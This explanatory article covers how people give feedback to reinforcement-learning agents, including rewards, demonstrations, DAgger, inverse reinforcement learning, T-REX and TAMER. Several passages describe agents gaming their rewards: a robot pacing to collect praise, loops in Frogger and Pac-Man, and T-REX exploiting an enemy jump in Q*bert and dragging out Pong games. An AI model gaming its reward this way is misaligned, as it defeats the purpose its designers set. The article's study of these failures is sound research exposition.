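# How people can give feedback to reinforcement-learning agents, and when agents need it to match human values

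## How is an agent trained by reward, and where can a person come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board and video games, control robots and steer weather balloons. Developers also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The reward usually comes from a rule a programmer wrote in advance. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, and for others the system would need far too many trials to learn from it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for people to teach the system directly, by showing it what to do, judging what it does, correcting it or talking to it. These are all forms of human feedback, and the person who gives it is the teacher.

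### Reward, policy and return

Suppose a household robot has to cross a living room to reach a door, and its owner wants the rug in the way to stay clean. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use a similar task as their illustration in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Their robot crosses a small grid to a goal, and what matters is whether it goes on the rug, whether the rug gets dirty and whether the robot reaches the goal.

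The robot is the *agent*. At each moment it is in some *state* (here, the square of floor on which it stands) and takes an *action* (a move to a neighbouring square). Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. The states and actions of one crossing, in order, make up a *trajectory*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ as a sum whose first terms are

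R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, s₁ and a₁ the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes; at 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off its worth.

Suppose the door is four moves away in a straight line, the second and third moves land on the rug, and going around it takes six moves. Let the reward be 10 for reaching the door and −3 for each move onto the rug, with γ at 0.9. The straight route returns 10 × 0.9³ − 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.9², or 2.16. The detour returns 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90, so the best policy goes around the rug. Without the penalty, the straight route would return 7.29 and the best policy would cross the rug. It would also cross with any penalty below about 0.81 per move, because the two extra moves would then reduce the return more than the penalties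 would. The programmer therefore needs to know how much the owner minds a dirty rug compared with a slow robot, and few owners could express that as a number.

Training changes the policy to raise its *expected return*, which is the return averaged over chance events such as wheel slips and any randomness in the policy itself. Many methods do this by estimating values. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from s onwards. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two routes, the starting square has a value of 4.03, and the first move has an advantage of +1.87 on the detour and −1.87 on the straight route. These quantities matter for human feedback because researchers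 disagree about which of them a person's "good" or "bad" expresses.

### Finding the reward and tracing it back

An untrained robot does not know where the door is or that the door is worth a reward of 10. It has to find behaviour that earns reward before it can learn to repeat it, and this search is called *exploration*. In the simplest method described in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. That probability has to be high enough that the agent doesn't settle for the first thing that worked, but low enough that it uses what it has learned.

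Random search does badly when rewards are rare. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player earns 100 points for solving the first room, according to The Gradient's 2021 essay *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs*, but a random player seldom gets that far. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that even on easier games an agent may need millions of training samples. A simulator can supply these easily, but a robot learning to cross a real living room cannot make millions of crossings, and it would damage the rug early in training.

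A person can help a good deal here. The owner can steer the robot to the door once, or name an intermediate goal ("get to the end of the sofa first") and let the robot work out the moves. In one experiment reported in the 2019 survey, people supplied the intermediate goals in Montezuma's Revenge and the agent learned the detailed movements by trial and error. It needed substantially fewer samples than conventional imitation of human play. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that a person can help an agent stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. A robot that has met only penalties on its way across the room may learn to stay where it is, and someone then has to show it that crossing earns more reward overall than staying.

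Once the agent has a score, it must work out which of its actions earned that score, a problem called *credit assignment*. If the robot learns only at the door that its crossing was worth 2.16, it has to compare many crossings to find out that the second and third moves lowered the score. Chess and Go are harder still, since the result comes only at the end of the game. A person watching can respond immediately and often, as the essay in The Gradient stresses. If an owner says "no" when the front wheels touch the rug, the robot has much less to work out, as long as the "no" comes at the right moment. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies timing and correctness as key influences on the quality of feedback.

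Kaufmann and colleagues note that feedback on single actions is by far the easiest to learn from but is often tedious to give. They also note that judging a whole crossing lets the teacher see everything in context, but the agent must then work out which actions deserve credit. A programmer can ease both problems without a teacher by *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for apparent progress, such as each square nearer the door. The agent may, however, collect the small rewards and neglect the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

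### The kinds of feedback

A person could in principle take the place of the reward function and score every action. Kaufmann and colleagues say this rarely works because it takes too much labour, the agent would have to wait for each score, and people find it hard to score consistently. In much recent work, researchers instead ask people about a sample of the agent's behaviour and use the answers to fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that predicts the reward while the agent goes on training. This is what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means.

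Metz and colleagues distinguish five established classes of feedback that people can give: quantitative, comparative, corrective, demonstrative and descriptive. The table lists the quantitative class as "evaluative", the more common word. It also has a separate row for implicit feedback, although in their scheme "implicit" describes how a person expresses feedback and can apply to several classes.

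| Kind | What the person does | What the agent receives | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Watches a crossing and praises, blames or rates it | A number or a good/bad label for an action, a stretch of behaviour or a whole trajectory | Judge the task |
| Comparative | Watches two crossings and picks the better | An order between two trajectories, usually without the size of the difference | Judge the task |
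| Corrective | Pushes the robot off the rug, or changes its planned route | An improved version of something the agent did | Judge the task, and perform or describe the part that went wrong |
| Demonstrative | Steers the robot round the rug to the door | A record of states and, usually, actions | Perform the task |
| Descriptive | States a rule: no wet wheels on the rug | Information about features of behaviour, which a program must translate into reward | Describe the task |
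| Implicit | Winces, or wipes the rug afterwards | A signal whose meaning a statistical model must infer | None of the three on purpose; the person only reacts or acts as usual |

Which kind is practical often depends on the last column. Zhang and colleagues explain that a person may be able to judge a task they can't demonstrate, just as a sports coach can improve an athlete who plays far better than the coach could. A robot with many joints, or a body unlike a human one, may be nearly impossible for its owner to steer but still easy to judge. Feedback that is easier to give can still take more work in total. The 2026 scoping review describes binary ratings as fast and undemanding, but each rating carries so little detail that the agent needs more of them.

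Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers to develop their scheme, which describes feedback along nine dimensions. Three concern the person: what they intend, whether they express it explicitly, and whether they volunteer it or answer a request. Three concern the content: whether it addresses one behaviour or compares several, whether it is about a particular instance or a general feature, and whether it is about something the agent did or something it might do. The last three are how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many options the person has, and whether the feedback is the agent's only source of reward. These distinctions have practical uses. For example, if owners comment only when they feel like it, their silence may mean consent, but if the robot asks for a rating after every crossing, there is no such silence to interpret.

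One of their examples resembles the rug example. A robot has carried a wet mop over a carpet. The owner may complain that the carpet got wet, which concerns observed behaviour; say that the robot should have walked round, which concerns a path it never took; or make it a rule that the robot must keep off the carpet whenever it holds a mop, which also covers new rooms and future days. The agent learns something different from each response, even though the owner's annoyance is the same. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) draws on this line of work to list six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions.

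Other surveys divide the field differently. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 and 2021 surveys describe five alternatives to hand-written rewards and step-by-step demonstrations: evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, demonstrations without a record of the actions (such as online videos), and attention, which an eye tracker can record to show an agent which parts of a scene matter. Kaufmann and colleagues list eleven classes of feedback and sort them by their role in training a reward model. Seven can train one on their own: critique, comparisons, judgments of progress within a single trajectory, rough reward functions, social behaviour such as facial reactions, improvements, and natural language. Emergency stops and labels of what is important in a scene can only supplement these. The remaining two, traces of how a feature rises or falls and judgments of similarity, help the model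 to represent behaviour before it learns what people like.

Demonstrations are not among the eleven classes. People usually record them beforehand rather than in response to what the agent does, so Kaufmann and colleagues treat them as a way to initialise a reward model that other feedback then refines. They also consider an emergency stop too sparse to teach much by itself, whereas Jeon and colleagues analyse it alongside demonstrations and comparisons, as another choice that reveals what a person wants. These differences come mostly from the question each work addresses, and the classes overlap. For example, when an owner pushes the robot off the rug, a program can store the new path as a demonstration or as the winner in a comparison with the old one.

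### Helping with a goal and defining it

Feedback of any of these kinds can either help an agent reach a goal that a reward function has already set or define the goal itself. This distinction matters more than the kind of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use it to separate RLHF from what they call assisted reinforcement learning, in which outside information helps the agent achieve the task without defining it.

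Suppose the reward function in the rug example already contains the penalty of 3. An owner who points out the detour saves the robot time, but with enough trials the robot would have found the detour anyway. If the owner recommends a bad route, the returns will eventually reveal the mistake, provided the robot keeps exploring. If the reward function instead covers only the door, crossing the rug is the best policy, with a return of 7.29 against 5.90 for the detour, and more practice will only reinforce that policy. The robot can then learn only from a person that the rug matters, and if that person's feedback is wrong, the robot has no independent score with which to correct it. For the same reason, researchers find it hard to measure how well an agent has done when no reward function is known.

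The same form of feedback can replace the task reward or guide the agent alongside it, and the person giving the feedback might not notice the difference. In TAMER, an early method for training agents on praise and blame, the agent maximises the approval it predicts from its trainer, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes the method as a replacement for the task reward. Policy shaping treats a person's verdicts as labels for right and wrong actions and combines them with what the agent learns for itself. The same paper classes it as guidance alongside a reward.

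One machine may need both sorts of help. A household robot can learn in a factory to grip, clean and prepare food, using rewards its makers specify, but as the essay in The Gradient remarks, only the people it lives with can decide how much dressing goes on their salad or how to rearrange the bedroom. The distinction is not sharp, because somebody chose the factory's rewards too. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward function that a person writes down as only evidence of what that person wants. A goal counts as "already given" when its stated reward describes what people want from the task well enough, as winning does in chess.

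When feedback has to define the goal, it matters whether it conveys human values or momentary approval. From here on, *human values* are what people would, on reflection, want an agent's conduct to respect. This deliberately broad definition includes a household's wish for a clean rug as well as honesty and the safety of bystanders. *Momentary approval* is what a person endorses when giving feedback, given what they have seen and how long they have had to think.

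A person's feedback often matches what they would want on reflection. The two differ when an owner in a hurry waves the robot across the rug and regrets it that evening, or gives a good rating to a quick crossing without noticing the wet tracks at the far edge. In both cases the feedback is sincere, but it favours conduct the owner would reject if they knew more or thought longer. Reflection does not always produce a single answer. Metz and colleagues observe that a true reward function may not exist where the only standard is a subjective and possibly inconsistent preference, as in matters of taste. In such cases an agent can respect a person's values in several ways, and its reward model has no single correct number to recover.

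## What does an agent learn from being shown what to do?

The owner of the household robot could steer it round the rug to the door thirty times and record the runs as demonstrations. The robot can copy the moves, which gives it a policy straight away. It can also infer a reward function that would make the moves sensible and then train on that reward, perhaps finding routes the owner never took. Copying is simpler, but its main difficulty comes after the robot makes a mistake.

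### Copying the teacher's actions

*Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning, which fits a rule to examples with known answers. Here the examples are situations, and the answers are the actions the teacher took in them. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts those actions as well as it can. This requires no reward function or trial and error, which usually saves samples and makes training more stable, as Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

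Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a program meets in use resemble those in training. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a robot's actions determine which situations it meets next. If the robot turns one square too early, it ends up on the rug, where its owner never took it, so it has no example to follow. It has to guess its next move, which may take it further from the recorded examples. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *covariate shift* or *distribution shift*. Dean Pomerleau noticed it in 1988, when he trained a neural network to drive a van by imitating a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it.

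Small error rates add up over a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Whether the other 63% of attempts matter depends on how well the policy recovers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1:

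J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost, π* the teacher's policy, π the clone, and ε the clone's error rate in the situations that the teacher reaches. T is squared because the clone can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can spoil the steps after it. If ε is 1% and T is 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is failure at every step, so it guarantees nothing. If ε is 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task.

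If a robot makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never recovers, it spends on average 4.9 steps of a 100-step task off course and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course. A robot that recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course.

### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

More recordings of perfect crossings do little to help, because they all show the same few squares. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects examples from the situations the learner actually reaches. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. The learner then runs that policy, and the teacher labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken there. The program adds these labels to the earlier examples, trains a new policy on everything,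 and repeats the process. If the robot has strayed onto the rug, the owner's label gives it a move that leads back off.

This improves the guarantee. Suppose a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and u equal to 3, the limit is 3 instead of the earlier 100. The improvement depends on the teacher being able to repair mistakes. If the robot can fall down the stairs, u may be as large as T, which brings the limit back to T²ε.

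The first DAgger experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for images from the game, and the program fitted a simple linear controller to these examples. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Ordinary cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. The DAgger controller had almost stopped falling off the track after five rounds, and after 15 it never fell. A controller trained with an earlier iterative method, which blends several policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

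In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario had no examples of jumping from right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger produced such examples because its learner also got stuck during training. With DAgger, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the teacher took some of the actions in the early rounds, which gave the learner more varied situations.

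These labels are harder to collect than demonstrations. A planning program can label thousands of situations, but a person gets tired and has to judge the right steering angle for a kart they are not driving. The learner also has to make mistakes before anyone can label the situations they lead to. This does no harm in a racing game, but a physical robot would have to drive over the rug or have a worse accident.

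### When cloning copes with long tasks

Cloning remained the usual way to learn from recordings despite the discouraging bound. Foster and colleagues investigated why, and found that the poor bound for long tasks was partly due to how cloning had been analysed. They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which most practitioners already use. It penalises a policy more heavily the lower the probability the policy assigned to the teacher's action.

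Their argument counts whole trajectories instead of single steps. Let R be the largest return that a trajectory can earn. When a clone agrees with its teacher throughout a crossing, it earns what the teacher would have earned. Its expected shortfall is therefore at most R times the share of crossings in which the two would ever disagree. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with n demonstrations,

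J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where J now stands for expected return, N is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates and δ at 5%, 848 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of R, whether the crossing takes ten moves or a thousand. Real networks can represent far more than 1,000 policies, so the figure of 848 is only an illustration. What matters is that the length of the task does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn reward, R itself grows with length, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to length and not to its square.

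The older calculation got its squared term by combining two worst cases. The error rate per step can stay high after much training when the mistakes are concentrated in a few trajectories, but mistakes do the most damage when they are spread over many. The new bound does not assume both cases at once.

This result requires that the learner be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. It also requires the learner to use the same network at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If a separate policy governs each step, DAgger can still need fewer demonstrations. If the network can only approximate the teacher, dependence on length can return under some measures of the approximation. When the teacher acts partly at random and every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and asking the teacher for labels doesn't generally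 prevent this.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beam Rider, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps. As tasks got longer, the clone's shortfall hardly changed on the walker and shrank slightly on Beam Rider. It did grow in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings needed a more complex policy. All the teachers were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's policy. A human owner seldom steers the same way twice, and nobody can verify that a network can represent the owner's habits. The results therefore weaken the case against cloning on long tasks but don't show that people can rely on it.

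Many robot actions are continuous, which creates a further difficulty. A clone can match "turn left" exactly, but it will almost never reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal place. Counting the trajectories that contain a disagreement is therefore useless, since almost all of them do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system would settle down by itself. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the robot's movement and an imperfect policy. If that loop enlarged a deviation by a tenth at each step, one millimetre would become nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Exponential growth is a worst case, so the proof is consistent with the walking figure's good results.

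### Demonstrations for robots and language-model agents

The worst case still matters because robot builders rely heavily on cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes imitating experts as a dominant technique for self-driving vehicles, control from camera images and large robot models. It studies two remedies that leave the learning procedure largely unchanged. With *action chunking*, the policy carries out a short sequence of actions before responding to new observations, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. With exploratory data collection, the demonstrator deliberately strays from the ideal path to give the learner examples of recovery. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also finds that demonstrations with good coverage prevent errors from compounding,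 even in unstable systems, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may help.

Large language models also begin with a form of cloning. They learn to predict the next word of existing text. Foster and colleagues point out that this amounts to cloning with the logarithmic loss if one treats each word as an action. Developers can then use demonstrations of a task to start further training, as they have for game-playing and reasoning models.

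Compounding errors became a practical concern once developers trained language models as agents for tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. One bad edit changes everything the agent sees later. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) observes that the shift affects the agent's history as well as the code. The model chooses each action based on the entire attempt so far, including its own earlier reasoning, and that history soon differs from anything in the expert's recordings. In the paper's method, the student model starts the task and an expert model takes over at a random turn, without being told that another model took the earlier steps. The student then trains on the expert's continuation, which begins from a situation the student actually reached. The method lacks DAgger's full guarantee because the expert's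 actions produce the situations after the handover, but it efficiently yields a whole run of examples from one attempt.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original method. Student and teacher models share control from turn to turn, and the teacher supplies the labels for the situations they reach. The paper presents this as a compromise between two common ways of training agents. Training on recordings of a teacher gives the student guidance at every step, but in situations it may never meet. Training on a verifiable reward, such as a passed test, uses the student's own attempts, but the student learns only how each one ended. With student models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, the method gave consistent gains on software-engineering tasks not used in training. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write tests for hardware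 designs, cites earlier work that also identified training only on expert trajectories as a central cause of failure in web-browsing agents.

The teachers in these projects are stronger language models, which can label thousands of situations without the human labour that made DAgger expensive. The student learns to do what the stronger model does, including any faults it has, and human feedback reaches the student only through what people taught that model.

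### Inferring the reward behind the demonstration

A robot trained by behavioral cloning to go around one rug may not handle a second one correctly. If it had inferred that the owner dislikes wet rugs, it could plan a route through any room. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to make this kind of inference. It starts from a policy, or demonstrations of one, and searches for a reward function under which that policy would be optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell introduced the standard formulation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

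Too many reward functions fit the demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the owner's, because every return is zero. Less trivial reward functions cause more trouble. In the rug example, any penalty above about 0.81 per move makes the detour the best policy, so the owner's choice of the detour fits a penalty of 1, 3 or 300 equally well.

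The choice of penalty matters once the room changes. Suppose new furniture lengthens the detour from six moves to ten, so that going round returns 3.87. Crossing the rug returns 5.58 if the penalty is 1, but 2.16 if it is 3. A robot that had inferred a penalty of 1 would therefore cross, while one that had inferred 3 would go round, although both penalties fit the original demonstrations perfectly. More demonstrations in the old room would not show which penalty is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

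Researchers therefore need a way to choose among the candidate reward functions. One family of methods chooses the reward function under which the teacher's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends this approach when one reward function is clearly better than the rest. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the margin rule introduces its own bias when no reward function is clearly better.

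*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the teacher acts well but imperfectly. It describes each trajectory by its features, such as the number of moves on the rug. It then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same average features as the demonstrations. Of all the distributions that pass this test, it takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because any other would assume something that the demonstrations do not support. The result has a simple form, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out:

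P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ, w holds the weight of each feature in the reward, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but worse ones remain possible. The method chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose there are only two routes, and in ten crossings the owner goes round the rug nine times and cuts across it once. The only feature is the number of moves on the rug, which is 2 for the straight route and 0 for the detour. With a weight of zero, both routes are equally likely, so the model predicts an average of one rug move per crossing, but the owner averages 0.2. The training program lowers the weight until the two averages agree, at about −1.10, which is a penalty of 1.10 per rug move. The zero reward no longer fits as well as any other, because it makes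 the ten recorded crossings about 40 times less probable than the fitted penalty does.

The answer still depends on the model's assumptions. The example has no feature for distance, so the penalty of 1.10 combines the owner's dislike of wet rugs with their impatience at the longer walk. If the owner had gone round all ten times, the fitted penalty would grow without limit. A careless owner who minds wet rugs a great deal could also go round nine times in ten, just like a careful owner who minds them a little. A later theorem on irrational demonstrators shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they err. The formula also assumes that the teacher chooses a whole trajectory at once, which suits a world where actions have predictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits a successor, maximum causal entropy, with addressing a main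 theoretical drawback of the original method.

### Learning to do better than the demonstrator

An agent trained by cloning generally cannot outperform its teacher, because the training objective rewards agreement with the teacher, faults included. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves some room to improve on the teacher, but only by correcting occasional slips. In the example above, a robot that maximises the fitted reward goes round the rug every time, while the owner did so nine times in ten. But if the owner cuts across the rug in most of the recordings out of habit, the method infers that wet rugs are acceptable.

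Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to get past this limit by adding a ranking. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of mediocre demonstrations ordered from worst to best and trains a neural network to assign rewards to situations so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. If the network predicts a total reward of 3 for one demonstration and 2 for another, the model gives the first a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%, of being the better one. Training raises this probability if the first demonstration is ranked higher and lowers it if the second is. A reward of zero everywhere would give 50% for every pair, so a single ranked pair is enough to count against it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a new agent on the learned reward. If that reward captures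 what distinguishes poor play from fair play, the agent may be able to play better than the best demonstration.

For their main Atari experiment, Brown and colleagues took 12 games played by a reinforcement-learning agent at various early stages of its training and ranked them by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not get them from the screen. The new agent trained for 50 million frames. The T-REX scores below are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs. The last column gives scores for a form of cloning that used the same recordings and, like T-REX, had no access to the demonstrator's actions.

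| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four. But a high score doesn't prove that the method inferred the aim of the game. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly beyond the demonstrations, but the agent chanced on a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result. The evidence that the method extrapolated is stronger in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where predicted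 and true returns continued to rise together for play much better than the demonstrations.

Results on simulated robots were similarly mixed. T-REX learned from demonstrations in which a two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, covered at most 12.5 units of distance, and its policy covered 46.9. A policy trained directly on the true reward covered 199.1. With a four-legged robot, the demonstrations reached 54.6 units but T-REX's policy covered only 7.3, and its learned reward matched the true one less closely than it did for HalfCheetah.

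In these experiments, a program produced the demonstrations and the game or simulator ranked them, so no people were involved. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players in five Atari games, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of them, with 6,869 points against 875 in Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders, and about 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It lost to the best novice in Ms Pacman, by 551 to 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge, by 0 to 2,600. Those two games, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives.

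In another test, paid online workers watched pairs of the program's games and chose the better one. Six workers voted on each pair, and the majority choice matched the true scores 88% of the time in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers did little better than chance, T-REX's score fell from 586.8 to 0.03.

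## What does an agent learn from praise and criticism?

An owner who has no time to steer the household robot round the rug can still watch it and say "good" or "bad". A program can turn these words into +1 and −1 and give them to a reinforcement-learning algorithm as rewards. But the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, while the owner is only commenting on what the robot has just done. Researchers have proposed several other ways to interpret the comments, and the same words can produce quite different behaviour depending on which interpretation the program uses.

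### Why praise makes a poor reward

Suppose the robot stands five steps from the door. The owner says "good" (+1) whenever it steps towards the door and ignores steps back. The task ends at the door, and γ is 0.99. Walking straight there returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9. Pacing forward and back forever earns a reward on every second move and returns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50. A good learning algorithm will therefore learn to pace, and more training won't change this, because pacing earns more of this reward than finishing.

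Scolding the robot for stepping back solves the problem only if the owner rarely misses a step. With −1 for every step back, pacing returns about 0.5. If the owner misses half of them, pacing returns about 25, still five times as much as finishing. A large reward at the door can also help. A robot one step from the door can still get 49.75 by pacing if its steps back go unpunished, so the door must be worth about 49 times as much as a single "good" for finishing to return more than pacing.

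*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule that lets programmers add small rewards for progress without creating such loops. They give each state s a fixed score Φ(s), with zero at the end of the task, and set the bonus for moving from s to s′ at γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the score of the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. People don't calculate encouragement this way, and Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that infrequent or inconsistent feedback can violate the rule.

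In their own experiments, they added feedback from a simulated teacher to the score in a small version of Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road. The agent could get stuck in an endless loop if each "right" was worth more than one point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which treating people's feedback as reward often led to similar cycles. Treating feedback as reward has worked in some cases, including the control of a prosthetic arm. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that the arm's controller learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback but did worse when the feedback became inconsistent.

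### Predicting what the teacher will say

An attentive teacher can consider an action's later effects before judging it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore concluded that the agent doesn't need to add up judgments over time. Their method, TAMER, fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the teacher would judge action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In the pacing example, the prediction rises towards 1 for a step forward and stays at 0 for a step back, so the robot walks to the door.

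In the original version, the prediction is w · f, a weighted sum of features f that describe the situation and the action. After a judgment h, the program updates the weights:

w ← w + α(h − w · f)f

where α is a small step size. If the owner says "good" (h = 1) and the model predicted 0.4, the update closes part of the gap of 0.6. A "good" that the model fully expected changes nothing. Silence changes nothing either, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or gone away satisfied. The agent usually doesn't need random exploration, since criticism lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action looks better.

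People take time to react, and by the time the teacher responds, a fast agent has already done something else. TAMER spreads each judgment over recent actions according to the probability that the teacher meant each one. In Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a judgment arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER then averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and uses the average as f in the update.

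Nine people trained agents to play Tetris with two keys, one for praise and one for criticism. By the third game their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, whereas the best comparable learner without a teacher needed about 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Teaching therefore saved many games, but the agents remained far from the best possible play. In Mountain Car, which had 19 teachers, agents trained by the best five consistently beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version of the algorithm tuned for 20 attempts. The four teachers without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

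A weighted sum of features is too simple for an agent that sees only the pixels of a screen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the method on Atari Bowling. Before any teaching, they trained part of the network to compress two game images from 51,200 numbers to 100. A 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 judgments, and the network could learn much faster than a person could press keys, so they stored every judgment and trained on it repeatedly.

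Each of the nine teachers played two games, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their teachers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their teachers. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. Published versions still played badly after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game gives little reward along the way. The original TAMER also failed to learn from the pixels.

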